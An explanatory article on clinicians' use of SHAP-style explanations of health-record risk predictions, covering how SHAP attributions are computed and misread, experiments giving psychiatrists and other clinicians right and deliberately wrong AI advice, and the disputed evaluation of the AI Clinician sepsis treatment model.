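# How clinicians use SHAP-style explanations of risk predictions from health records

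## What a clinician sees when a risk score comes with SHAP values

Hospitals use computer models to estimate which patients are likely to become dangerously ill, die, or return soon after going home. These models take tabular data from the electronic health record (rows and columns of vital signs, laboratory results, diagnoses and drugs) and produce a risk prediction, an estimate of how likely a particular event is. Many of the more accurate models combine their inputs in ways nobody can follow by inspecting the arithmetic, so developers often add a feature attribution, which scores how much each input moved one prediction. A popular method is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). The term "SHAP-style explanation" covers any display of contributing factors for one patient, whether the factors come from SHAP, another attribution method, or experimenters who wrote them by hand.

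Developers hope that doctors and nurses who see the factors behind a risk score will know better when to act on it and when to ignore it. Whether they do is an empirical question, and the answer depends partly on what SHAP values represent, which is easy to misunderstand.

### The score itself

The Epic Deterioration Index, made by the health-record company Epic Systems, is a fairly typical risk model. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* describes its use at Stanford Hospital. Every 15 minutes, the model uses 31 clinical measures from the record to calculate a score from 0 to 100. A higher score means a higher predicted risk of a call to the rapid response team, a transfer to intensive care, a cardiopulmonary arrest or a death in hospital. When a patient reached 65, an automatic alert went to the nurse and the physician,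 who then held a short structured discussion with a checklist. In the hospital's own validation, about one in five patients flagged at that threshold went on to have an event, and the alerts caught about one in five events (precision and recall were both 20%).

Epic also sells a model for sepsis, the organ failure that an infection can cause. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested its second version on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. They set the alert threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. Between 13% and 26% of the flagged encounters involved sepsis. Most alerts were false alarms, so a clinician who receives an alert has good reason to ask what produced it.

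Neither score includes advice about what to do. Other systems make treatment recommendations, proposing a drug, dose or other action. Developers attach the same kinds of explanation to these recommendations as to risk scores.

### Bars, waterfalls, force plots and lists

The simplest graphical display is a bar chart. Each input has a horizontal bar, with the longest at the top, and the bar's colour or direction shows whether the input raised or lowered the prediction.

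A waterfall plot shows how the bars add up to a patient's prediction. According to SHAP's *waterfall plot* documentation, the plot starts at the bottom with the average prediction. Each row then moves the running total to the right in red or to the left in blue, until the top row reaches the prediction for this patient. The plot has at most ten rows by default, so a model with 31 inputs would get nine named bars and a tenth that combines the remaining 22.

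A force plot shows the same numbers on a single line, with red segments on one side for the features that raise the prediction and blue segments on the other for those that lower it. The simplest version has no graphics, only a score and a few "contributing factors", such as "lactate 4.1, respiratory rate 28", often without showing how much each one contributed.

Some of these displays describe one patient and others describe a whole population, and ranked bars can do either. A factor that ranks first across an intensive care unit may contribute nothing to a particular patient's prediction. *Interpretable machine learning for in-hospital mortality prediction in ICU patients*, which models deaths after brain injury, uses bar charts of average contribution size for the model in general, and waterfall and force plots for individual patients.

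### How SHAP divides up a prediction

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) based SHAP on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who contributed to it. In SHAP, the players are the model's inputs, and the payoff is the difference between this patient's prediction and the average prediction.

Take a sepsis model with only two inputs, blood lactate (which tends to rise when tissues lack oxygen) and respiratory rate. With neither input known, the predicted risk is 10%. With lactate only it is 20%, with respiratory rate only it is 16%, and with both it is 34%. There are 24 points to divide. The difficulty is that the contribution of each input depends on which one comes first:

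| Order in which the inputs become known | Lactate adds | Respiratory rate adds |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate, then respiratory rate | 10 (from 10% to 20%) | 14 (from 20% to 34%) |
| Respiratory rate, then lactate | 18 (from 16% to 34%) | 6 (from 10% to 16%) |
| Average | 14 | 10 |

SHAP averages each feature's contribution over the possible orders of adding the features. Lactate receives (10 + 18)/2 = 14 percentage points and respiratory rate receives (6 + 14)/2 = 10, for a total of 24. A waterfall plot would start at 10%, rise by 10 points and then by 14, and end at 34%.

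The general formula does the same for any number of inputs. Let *F* be the set of all *M* inputs, let *S* be any group of inputs that leaves out input *i*, and let *v*(*S*) be the expected prediction when only the inputs in *S* have known values. The contribution of input *i* is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracketed term is the change in the prediction when input *i* joins the group *S*. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. With two inputs, both fractions equal one half, which gives the table above.

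Lundberg and Lee show that SHAP values are the only additive contributions with three properties. The contributions add up exactly to the prediction, and an absent input receives zero. If the model changes so that an input's effect grows or stays the same whatever the other inputs are, that input's contribution does not fall. Contributions with all three properties can still mislead a reader about the patient.

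In the worked example, lactate alone adds 10 points and respiratory rate alone adds 6, but together they add 24. The extra 8 points come from the combination of fast breathing and high lactate, and SHAP gives half of them to each input. A clinician who sees the bar "lactate: +14" cannot tell that 4 of those points depend on the respiratory rate.

Most models cannot run with a blank in the data, so when an input is treated as "not known", SHAP software fills the blank with values from a background dataset of other patients, runs the model on each version, and averages the results. By the strict definition, those values should come from patients who resemble this one on the known inputs. That is hard to do, so a common shortcut treats the inputs as independent and uses values from any patient in the dataset. The software may then run the model on patients who could not exist, such as someone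 on high-flow oxygen with the vital signs of a person about to go home.

Calculating exact SHAP values quickly becomes unmanageable as the number of inputs grows. With 31 inputs there are more than two billion possible groups of inputs, so in practice the software samples some of them or exploits the structure of a particular type of model.

LIME, another common attribution method, is a year older than SHAP. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed making many altered copies of a case, obtaining the model's prediction for each copy, and fitting a simple linear formula to those predictions, with more weight on the copies closest to the original. The coefficients of that formula are the explanation. In the paper's opening example, a model predicts flu, and the explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for it and the absence of fatigue as evidence against.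 LIME does not divide up a fixed gap as SHAP does, and its contributions need not add up to the prediction. The result also depends on what the analyst counts as "close". Lundberg and Lee found that LIME's usual settings do not reproduce the Shapley values, and they derived a weighting that does.

Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that a doctor with such a list is "much better positioned" to decide whether to trust the model, because doctors have prior knowledge to compare the list with. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the flu case was only an illustration. In their closest experiment, non-experts picked the better of two text classifiers.

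### What the contributions do not mean

A feature's contribution describes the model, not the disease. The best-known illustration in medicine predates SHAP. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s that aimed to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the rest at home. One of the project's systems learned a rule from the data that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment reduced their death rate below that of pneumonia patients in general. Without that treatment, their risk would have been much higher.

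Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer model to 14,199 patients from the same project and found the asthma effect again. Their model was a sum of separate curves, one for most inputs, so they could read the effect directly without SHAP. If a developer attached SHAP to an opaque model trained on these records, an asthmatic patient would very probably get a blue bar labelled "asthma", pointing towards lower risk. The bar would describe the model accurately, but a doctor who took it as a fact about asthma might send the patient home.

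The same case is also an argument for explanations. The project's neural networks were its most accurate models, but the researchers declined to use them on patients because nobody could check what other patterns like the asthma rule they contained. A doctor who sees the blue bar might spot the problem, but only if they know how hospitals treat asthmatics and the factor looks odd to them. Many such factors would look normal, as antibiotics do in a sepsis warning, although a doctor who has ordered antibiotics may well suspect an infection already. The first version of Epic's sepsis model included antibiotics as a predictor, which Wong and colleagues list among the possible reasons for its poor performance. According to Epic, more than 100 health care organisations still used that version in August 2025.

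It follows that a contribution is not a cause, and that changing the input need not change the outcome. Dillon, LaRiviere, Lundberg and colleagues show this in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, using simulated data about subscribers to a product, so that the true causes are known. According to SHAP, customers who report more bugs are more likely to renew. In the simulation, reporting a bug has no effect on renewal, and running into bugs makes renewal less likely. But people who need the product use it a lot, and heavy users both report bugs and renew. Advertising also has no effect in the simulation but gets a positive contribution, because it tracks two things that do matter. This error is more worrying than the one about bugs, because it is plausible that more advertising would increase renewals. The model got the effect of the regional economy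 about right, because the economy was unrelated to any other input or hidden cause, but inputs in hospital data are rarely so independent.

This mistake also appears in medical papers. In discussing one patient's waterfall plot, *An explainable machine learning framework for cardiovascular risk prediction* calls weight a risk factor and age and blood pressure "protective factors for the predicted probability". This is technically true because it refers only to the prediction, but the next paragraph discusses explaining lifestyle changes to patients.

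The contributions also depend on the comparison population. In the worked example, the average prediction was 10%, a plausible figure for a general ward. If the software instead used a background dataset of intensive care patients whose average prediction was 30%, the model would still predict 34% for the same patient, but the contributions would add up to 4 percentage points instead of 24. A respiratory rate that is high for the ward may be low for intensive care, so its bar could change from red to blue. Displays rarely state which patients the software used for comparison, and clinicians are likely to assume, perhaps wrongly, that the comparison is with a healthy person or with their own other patients.

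The 14 and 10 above are percentage points, which is the natural way to read such a bar. For a common type of model, however, SHAP's software reports contributions in log-odds by default. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not. A contribution of +0.9 raises a patient's predicted risk from 1% to about 2.4%, from 10% to about 21%, or from 50% to about 71%, and the bar is the same length in each case. *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, an interview study with cardiovascular staff, found that most participants liked the coloured bars, but several could not at first make sense of the axis labels and units. One clinician said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is." A brief explanation cleared this up, although clinicians on a busy ward may not get one.

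Correlated inputs cause the most trouble in practice, because vital signs are so closely related. For example, a model might use both the current respiratory rate and its average over the past few hours, which are often nearly the same number. If the model relies on them equally, the 10 points for breathing become 5 and 5, and a third factor worth 7 now ranks above both. If the model learned to use only one of them, the independence shortcut gives that one all 10 points and the other none. The strict definition would still split the credit, because knowing one value tells you the other. All of these answers are defensible, but they produce different lists of factors.

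Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models*, tested SHAP explanations using records from an Australian hospital. Their models predicted whether an adult on a ward would trigger a "red flag" for deterioration within eight hours. The hospital's system had recorded which vital sign set off each flag, so the researchers could check whether SHAP's top factor was the same sign. Among correct warnings, the two matched in 48% of cases for a model built from decision trees and in 69% for a neural network.

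Much of the mismatch arose because the top factor in nearly four out of ten correct warnings from the tree model was an administrative one, such as length of stay, which cannot trigger a red flag. When the researchers excluded these cases, the match rate rose to between 75% and 80%. The low figure therefore does not show that SHAP misdescribed the model. Length of stay may well have moved the prediction most, even though a nurse at the bedside cannot examine or treat it.

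Brankovic and colleagues also compared explanations across different models and attribution methods. All of them agreed on the top factor in 84% of cases, on the top two in only 20%, and on the top three in less than 3%. Some of this disagreement is harmless, because two different vital signs can point to the same failing lungs. Still, a clinician who reads a list of three factors should know that another reasonable method would almost always have given a different three.

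### Opinion, movement and correctness

Given all this, "does the explanation help?" needs a more exact form before anyone can test it. Researchers have measured three rather different things.

Clinicians' opinions are the easiest thing to measure. Researchers show clinicians the display and ask whether they understand it, trust it or would like to have it. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, five clinicians from one institution rated SHAP explanations on seven statements, with averages between 3.60 and 4.60. The paper rightly warns against taking this as evidence of clinical benefit, because clinicians can like a display that has no effect on their decisions or makes those decisions worse.

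Movement is the change in a clinician's judgement after seeing the model's output. Researchers often ask for an estimate or decision before and after the advice, then calculate how far the person moved towards it (the weight of advice, which runs from 0 for not at all to 1 for all the way). Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, measured both opinion and a looser kind of movement. Their 39 nurses and physicians ranked the five most important signs of danger in a patient, saw an explanation, and could then change the ranking. After seeing an attribution display (from a method called Integrated Gradients, not SHAP), they changed the position of 0.81 factors on average. They also tended to agree that the display had increased their trust in the model. But the model rated all five patients in the study as high-risk, and an expert had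 confirmed beforehand that they looked high-risk. The participants never saw a prediction they should have rejected, so the extra trust could not do any harm. Brown and colleagues caution that the trust people report may not match what they do.

Correctness is whether the final decision was right. To measure it, researchers need a reference that does not come from the model, such as an expert panel's judgement or the patient's later course. Papers often report concordance, the share of decisions that match a reference. Concordance measures correctness when the reference is an expert panel's judgement, but when the reference is the model's advice, it measures only how often people followed that advice.

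An explanation can increase the number of correct decisions clinicians make without helping them tell good advice from bad. Clinicians can err by following wrong advice (overreliance) or by rejecting right advice (underreliance). Suppose an experiment has 100 cases with two options each, and the model is right in 80. Without an explanation, clinicians follow the advice 80% of the time whether it is right or wrong, so they decide correctly in 64 of the 80 cases where the model is right and 4 of the 20 where it is wrong, or 68 in all. With an explanation, they follow it 90% of the time, again whether it is right or wrong, so they decide correctly in 72 and 2 cases, or 74 in all. They make more correct decisions only because they defer to the model more often, and they also follow 18 wrong recommendations instead of 16.

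If the experimenters had included only the 80 cases with good advice, they would have seen correctness rise from 80% to 90% and missed any overreliance, because participants would have done best by copying the model every time. Only a study that includes wrong advice and reports those cases separately can detect overreliance. Ideally, clinicians would follow good advice more often and bad advice less often.

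It can be hard to tell whether a risk prediction is wrong. If the model gives a patient a 34% risk of sepsis and no sepsis develops, the prediction was not necessarily wrong, since about two thirds of such patients should not develop it. Errors are easier to define for treatment recommendations, because researchers can decide in advance which drug suits a written case, or vignette, and then deliberately recommend a different one. An experiment in which clinicians chose antidepressants used this approach.

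## Psychiatrists choosing antidepressants with right and wrong recommendations

Doctors who treat major depression can choose from about two dozen antidepressants, with little guidance on which will suit a particular patient. They often choose by trial and error, and about a third of patients are still not in remission after trying up to four drugs. Several research groups have trained models on health records to predict how a patient will do on each drug. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, studied how clinicians respond to recommendations from such a model, including some made deliberately wrong.

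The researchers recruited clinicians online over two days in August 2019, partly through a Facebook page for continuing medical education, and gave each a $20 gift card. The analysis covers 220 US clinicians, of whom 195 (89%) worked in psychiatry and 18 in primary care. The typical participant had prescribed antidepressants for ten years.

### The patients and the simulated model

The researchers wrote five vignettes, each describing a patient with depression who had tried without success a selective serotonin reuptake inhibitor, the most commonly prescribed kind of antidepressant. Each patient also had one medical problem that made certain drugs less suitable, and another that might look relevant but was not.

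Each participant worked through 17 scenarios in random order. Five scenarios, one per vignette, formed the no-advice condition. The other twelve included a recommendation, which was right in eight and wrong in four. Because there were only five vignettes, each patient appeared several times under a new name and age. Participants who recognised a patient may have repeated their earlier answer regardless of the recommendation, which would make the advice look less influential than it might be in practice.

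The recommendations came from expert ratings, not a model. Five specialists in psychiatric drugs, with an average of 26 years in practice, rated 24 antidepressants for each vignette as a best choice (1), a fair choice (0.5) or a worst choice (0). The most common rating became the drug's score. A right recommendation was a top-rated drug, and a wrong one was the lowest-rated drug. A participant's accuracy was the score of the drug they chose, so it measured agreement with the experts rather than with the recommendations.

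The screen highlighted one of five listed drugs. It also showed the predicted chance that the patient would stay on the drug for at least three months and the predicted risk that they would stop taking it. These figures were similarly good whether the highlighted drug was right or wrong, so psychiatrists could not use them to spot a wrong recommendation. In one vignette, the patient had heart disease related to high blood pressure, and the wrong recommendation was venlafaxine, which published guidelines rank lower for such patients.

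A psychiatrist could therefore catch the error from the vignette. The researchers changed only the top drug, so the same screen still showed four reasonable alternatives. Both features made the test fairly easy. A real model's mistakes may be harder to spot, and its other recommendations may be no better than the first.

The researchers also labelled each recommendation as coming from a different model, so that participants would not form a view of any one model's reliability. Clinicians in a hospital use the same tool for months and do form such a view.

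### Four kinds of explanation

Some recommendations came with no explanation. Others came with a placebo explanation, the single statement that "recommendations are based on patients' ICD-9 codes" (the diagnosis codes in a patient's record). This could be true of a real model, but it doesn't explain why a particular patient should take a particular drug. The placebo should have the same effect as a proper explanation if the presence of any explanation makes clinicians follow advice more readily, and a different effect if the content matters.

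The feature-based explanation listed four items from the patient's history that had supposedly contributed to the prediction. This SHAP-style explanation resembled the plain list of contributing factors that some hospital tools display, but the experimenters wrote it by hand because there was no model from which to calculate SHAP values.

That limits what we can learn about SHAP itself from the experiment. Suppose a real model recommended venlafaxine for the patient with heart disease. A SHAP plot might give the heart disease a bar close to zero, and an alert psychiatrist might notice that it had barely affected the recommendation. A hand-written list cannot expose such a mistake, because there is no model behind it. But plenty of real attribution displays would also show four unremarkable facts about the patient, and the experiment is a reasonable stand-in for those.

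The heuristic-based explanation gave rules of thumb for prescribing that applied to the patient, such as preferring a sedating drug for someone with insomnia. Two academic specialists had compiled the rules, which covered reasons for and against a drug. A clinician can check a rule like this against their own training, whereas with a feature list they have to work out why an item in the history should favour one drug over another.

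### What the advice did to the choices

The clinicians scored 0.357 on average without a recommendation, 0.384 with a right one, and 0.299 with a wrong one. The fall with wrong recommendations was statistically significant (p = 0.0018), but the rise with right ones was not (p = 0.37). Both effects were small, with the fall equal to about 0.16 standard deviations. Across all twelve scenarios with a recommendation, the average was 0.356, almost the same as without one.

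The simulated model alone would have scored 0.667, because the study was designed so that eight of its twelve recommendations scored 1 and four scored 0. The figure is therefore not evidence that any real model is this good. Participants could have matched it by copying the top recommendation every time, but they scored far below it.

The clinicians must have rejected most of the right recommendations. Following one always scored 1, so with an average score of 0.384 they can have done so at most 38% of the time, even if every other choice scored 0. By the same reasoning, they followed wrong recommendations less than three-quarters of the time. Underreliance was therefore the more frequent error, although clinicians who rejected the recommended drug may sometimes have chosen another good one.

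The scores look low for experienced psychiatrists, since someone who picked a fair drug every time would score 0.5. *Integrating AI Recommendations into the Pharmacologic Management of Major Depressive Disorder* (Jacobs, Perlis and colleagues, 2019), an earlier report on the same 220 clinicians, rated choices on a four-point scale from 0 (worst) to 3 (best). The averages were 1.69 without advice, 1.75 with right advice and 1.57 with wrong advice, so the typical choice fell between "poor" and "reasonable". The pattern is the same on both scales, which is reassuring about the scoring, but both reports describe the same experiment, so this is not a replication. All five experts came from the northeastern United States, and psychiatrists trained elsewhere may have had sound reasons to disagree with them.

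The results for each kind of explanation were as follows, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Explanation | Score with right advice | Score with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 (0.355–0.433) | 0.298 (0.250–0.345) |
| Placebo | 0.357 (0.318–0.397) | 0.311 (0.262–0.359) |
| Feature-based | 0.397 (0.356–0.437) | 0.262 (0.214–0.310) |
| Heuristic-based | 0.390 (0.352–0.428) | 0.327 (0.277–0.376) |
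| No-advice condition, for comparison | 0.357 (0.333–0.381) | 0.357 (0.333–0.381) |

The kind of explanation made no detectable difference when the advice was right. When it was wrong, clinicians scored 0.262 with the feature-based explanation, the only explanation condition in which they scored significantly lower than with no advice (p = 0.004).

### Did the explanation do the damage?

When the advice was wrong, clinicians scored 0.262 with the feature list and 0.298 without it. The gap of 0.036 is only about one standard error, estimated from the published intervals and assuming the two averages are independent. Gaps of that size often occur by chance, so this one does not show that the list made clinicians more likely to follow bad advice. Jacobs and colleagues report no significant difference between the explanation types.

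Wrong advice with a feature list was significantly worse than no advice, while wrong advice without an explanation was not, but the two did not differ significantly from each other. This pattern is common in statistics. Both scores were below 0.357, and only one happened to be far enough below it to reach significance. Significance was hard to reach because each participant saw only one wrong recommendation with each kind of explanation, which made those averages imprecise, and because the researchers applied a Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold the more comparisons there are.

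The paper gives a second p-value of 0.004, for an overall effect of explanation type when the advice was wrong. This test counted "no advice" as one of its five explanation types, so it could come out significant because wrong advice lowered accuracy, even if the explanation that came with it made no difference.

The placebo results do not much support the case against the feature list either. With wrong advice, clinicians scored 0.311 with the placebo and 0.298 with no explanation, so there is no sign that merely having an explanation made them more gullible. They scored 0.049 lower with the feature list than with the placebo, which would suggest that the list's content was the problem, but chance could also easily produce that gap. The largest gap, between the feature list and the prescribing rules, is 0.065, or just under two standard errors, before any correction for multiple comparisons.

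Jacobs and colleagues suggest that the feature list did badly because it gave less information than the rules. They cite psychological research in which people judged simpler explanations more probable. However, "simpler" in that research meant having fewer causes, and the two explanations here did not differ in their number of causes. The idea is worth testing, but this experiment was not designed to test it.

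Accuracy also does not measure whether psychiatrists followed the recommendation. A psychiatrist who accepts venlafaxine for the patient with heart disease scores 0, and so does one who rejects it and picks another unsuitable drug, but only the first has relied on the advice. The claim in the paper's discussion that explanations "can exacerbate issues of overreliance" is therefore an inference based on a fall in accuracy.

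We can roughly estimate uptake if we assume that a fixed share of clinicians copy the top recommendation, whether it is right or wrong, and that the rest ignore it. The copiers score 1 on right advice and 0 on wrong advice, and everyone else scores the same on both, so the gap between the two averages equals the share who copy. This share is 0.397 − 0.262, or 13.5%, with the feature list, 9.6% with no explanation, 6.3% with the prescribing rules, and 4.6% with the placebo. The feature list's lead over no explanation is less than one standard error, so if the list did raise uptake, the experiment was too small to show it.

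The data support the more modest conclusion that wrong recommendations made these clinicians' choices worse and that the feature list did not prevent this. This is discouraging for anyone who hoped the list would let psychiatrists catch a bad recommendation, whether or not the list itself did any harm.

### How often the model would have to be right

A hospital deciding whether to use such a tool would care about the balance between the gain from right advice and the loss from wrong advice. With the feature list, right advice raised the average score by 0.040 and wrong advice lowered it by 0.095. If the model is right in a share *p* of cases, the clinicians do as well with it as without it when

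$$0.397\,p+0.262\,(1-p)=0.357$$

which gives *p* = 0.095/0.135, or about 70%. In the experiment the model was right 66.7% of the time, so the expected score with the feature list was 0.352, slightly below the 0.357 that clinicians reached with no advice at all.

By the same calculation, the model would have to be right 61% of the time to break even with no explanation, and 48% of the time with the prescribing rules. With the placebo explanation, it would have to be right every time, because right advice brought no gain.

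These numbers are only an illustration. The gain of 0.040 was not statistically significant, and the break-even point is very sensitive to it. At the top of the confidence interval for right advice with the feature list (0.437), the model would need to be right only 54% of the time to break even. At the bottom (0.356), clinicians would do slightly worse than with no advice even if the model were always right.

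The calculation also treats a lost point and a gained point as equally important, although a drug that harms a patient may be much worse than a missed chance to prescribe a slightly better one. It assumes every mistake is as bad as recommending the lowest-rated drug, which is probably too pessimistic. It also assumes clinicians would respond to a wrong recommendation the same way however rare such recommendations were.

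That last assumption is doubtful, because people may stop checking a tool that is nearly always right. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues in which the AI's first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish its credibility. When later suggestions were wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. These drops are far larger than any in the antidepressant experiment, where participants had not seen the tool's track record. The break-even point for a more accurate model might therefore be higher than calculated.

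### Confidence, usefulness and familiarity with machine learning

After each choice, participants rated their confidence in it from 1 to 5. The averages were 3.67 without advice, 3.65 with right advice and 3.62 with wrong advice, and did not differ significantly, even though choices were worse with wrong advice.

On another five-point scale, the psychiatrists rated wrong recommendations as slightly less helpful than right ones (3.40 against 3.52, p = 0.0012), but this tiny difference did not prevent the loss of accuracy. The kind of explanation had no significant effect on either rating. Wrong advice with the feature list produced the lowest accuracy in the experiment, but a hospital that relied on a satisfaction survey would have missed the problem. Confidence in that condition was 3.67, the same as with no advice, and the helpfulness rating of 3.48 was the highest of the four wrong-advice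 conditions.

In 2019, Jacobs and colleagues saw the ratings as a reason to consider "design friction", which means deliberately adding difficulty to a display to make the user stop and think. They acknowledged that this takes time, which clinicians often lack. They also worked with clinicians to design a depression tool.

The findings on familiarity with machine learning are harder to interpret. Clinicians who said they were "not at all familiar" with it chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, while those who said they were "extremely familiar" did so only 5% of the time. Two thirds of the recommendations were right, so rejecting nearly all of them was a poor strategy, and accuracy fell as familiarity rose (a correlation of −0.19). Although they followed the recommendations less often, clinicians with more familiarity tended to rate them as more useful (0.32) and to be more confident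 (0.13).

A figure of 5% is also suspiciously low. Someone choosing at random from the 24 rated drugs would match the recommendation about 4% of the time, and a competent psychiatrist who ignored the recommendation should do better than that, since the right recommendations were top-rated drugs. These participants may have avoided the highlighted drug on purpose, or some may have clicked through the survey without much thought, which is a risk with paid online studies. Familiarity was also self-rated, and people may overstate it. This result doesn't show that training in machine learning makes clinicians better or worse at using it.

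### Other studies of clinicians and wrong advice

In *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist*, Maslej, Kloiber and colleagues (2023) also gave psychiatrists right and wrong advice about depression, but asked for ratings instead of prescriptions. The 83 participants were mostly from one Canadian hospital, and more than half were still in training. They read four clinical notes about a fictional patient, Jane Smith, each with a summary and a treatment recommendation. The researchers told some participants that an AI had written the summaries and recommendations, and others that Jane's own psychiatrist had. Two recommendations went against clinical guidelines. For example, one was to reduce Jane's dose at her second visit, although her medication was working.

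Participants had little trouble telling right recommendations from wrong ones, rating them 3.37 and 1.80 out of 5 on average. The gap was much wider than in the antidepressant experiment, where the helpfulness ratings were 3.52 and 3.40. The wrong advice may have been more obvious, but the question was also different. Maslej and colleagues asked how far participants agreed with the recommendation and whether it was the right decision for Jane, which required checking it against the note. A suggestion can influence psychiatrists choosing a drug without their judging it. Since the participants did not choose a treatment and saw no explanations, it remains unclear whether spotting the error would have protected them from it.

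Telling participants that the advice came from an AI made them rate right recommendations lower (3.13, against 3.61 when they believed a psychiatrist had written them). It made no significant difference to their ratings of wrong ones (1.75 against 1.86). The label seems to have made psychiatrists more suspicious of good advice without making them more alert to bad advice, although the difference between the two effects could be due to chance (p = 0.079). Only 6 of the 74 participants who answered the question about familiarity with AI placed themselves above the midpoint of the scale, compared with 96 of the 220 in the antidepressant experiment. This is another reason to be wary of the earlier familiarity results.

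Explanations helped more in a study of insulin dosing. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* reports that clinicians' accuracy hardly improved when they saw only an AI's recommended dose, but improved significantly when the dose came with a reasonable explanation. The paper suggests that doctors may be unwilling to follow a tool whose reasoning they cannot see. In the antidepressant experiment, by contrast, correct recommendations led to similar results with a feature list (0.397) and with no explanation (0.394). The quality of the explanations may account for some of the difference. The insulin researchers had checked theirs with statistical tests and expert reviews, whereas the antidepressant study used a short list that would have been similar for any drug.

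Two large studies of medical images tested explanations together with wrong advice. Jabbour, Fouhey, Shepard and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, asked hospital clinicians to diagnose the cause of patients' breathing failure, sometimes with predictions from deliberately biased models. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the biased predictions lowered the 457 participants' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and heatmaps showing that the model relied on irrelevant parts of the X-ray did not help them recover the lost accuracy. Unlike the hand-written feature list, these heatmaps came from the models themselves and exposed the fault.

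The other study seems more encouraging. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a preprint of work that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026, found that wrong advice barely changed the accuracy of 153 primary care physicians diagnosing skin conditions from photographs. But without help their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so they had little room to do worse. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that the physicians did best with the prediction alone. In the preprint, that advantage over explanations written by a language model was 8.1 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

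Xu and colleagues also tested 623 members of the public on an easier task, telling melanoma from a harmless mole. Wrong advice lowered their accuracy by 14.6 percentage points when they saw only the prediction and by 21.1 when a language model explained it, a significant difference (p = 0.035). The antidepressant data were inconclusive on this comparison. The result shows that an explanation can make wrong advice more harmful, at least for people without medical training who read a fluent written argument. The physicians were also somewhat susceptible. When they saw the AI's answer before giving their own, the share who were right only when the AI was right rose by 19 percentage points with the language model's explanations, more than with any other kind. The psychiatrists in the antidepressant experiment also saw the recommendation before choosing a drug.

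## Intensive care clinicians thinking aloud about sepsis treatment advice

In the antidepressant experiment, people wrote both the recommendations and the explanations, and experts rated every drug in advance. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023) studied advice from a working model on sepsis treatment, which rarely has an agreed right answer. The researchers gave 24 intensive care clinicians the model's advice with a chart of real SHAP values, and asked them to think aloud while they decided what to do.

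The decisions concerned low blood pressure, which in sepsis can deprive the organs of blood. Clinicians can give intravenous fluid, which refills the circulation, or vasopressors, drugs such as norepinephrine that narrow the blood vessels. Traditionally, they give fluid first, usually at least 30 mL per kilogram of body weight, and add vasopressors if the pressure stays too low, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*. Too much fluid can harm the organs, and the best balance is still disputed. The review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* concludes that recent trials favour neither generous nor sparing early use of fluid.

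### The AI Clinician

The model was a retrained copy of the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues built to learn better treatment from past records (*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, 2018). The original used 17,083 intensive care admissions and divided each patient's stay into four-hour periods. A clustering algorithm sorted these periods into 750 states, grouping periods with similar vital signs, laboratory results and other data. Each state has 25 possible treatments, which combine five levels of fluid with five levels of vasopressor.

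The model learns by reinforcement learning, a family of methods for choosing a series of actions that leads to a good final result. Survival to 90 days counts as +100 and death as −100, so a state from which 80% of patients survive is worth 80 − 20 = 60. Leaving aside any discount for later outcomes, the value of treatment *a* in state *s* is

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s'),\qquad V(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)$$

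Here *P* is the share of past patients in state *s* on treatment *a* who were in state *s′* four hours later, and *V* is the value of a state if patients get the best treatment from then on. The algorithm starts with a provisional treatment for each state. It calculates the value of each state under those treatments, switches each state to the best treatment according to those values, and repeats these two steps until no treatment changes. Every patient in the same state gets the same advice.

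### The dispute over its advice

Testing the model's advice on patients would have been unethical, so Komorowski and colleagues estimated its value from old records. Their method, weighted importance sampling, gives a lot of weight to patients whose doctors treated them much as the model would have, and very little to the rest. By this estimate, the model's choices were reliably better than the doctors'. In a separate set of hospitals, mortality was also lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the model's. The matching doses may not have caused the lower mortality, because patients who are easy to treat may be more likely both to get those doses and to live.

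Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out that in most of the original paper's 500 versions of the model, a policy of giving no drugs to anyone scored higher than the doctors did. They argued that the scoring method largely ignores very sick patients whom the model would have treated differently, while the doctors' score includes all their patients' deaths. They built their own version using data from 5,366 patients and showed one case in which it recommended no treatment during hours of low blood pressure.

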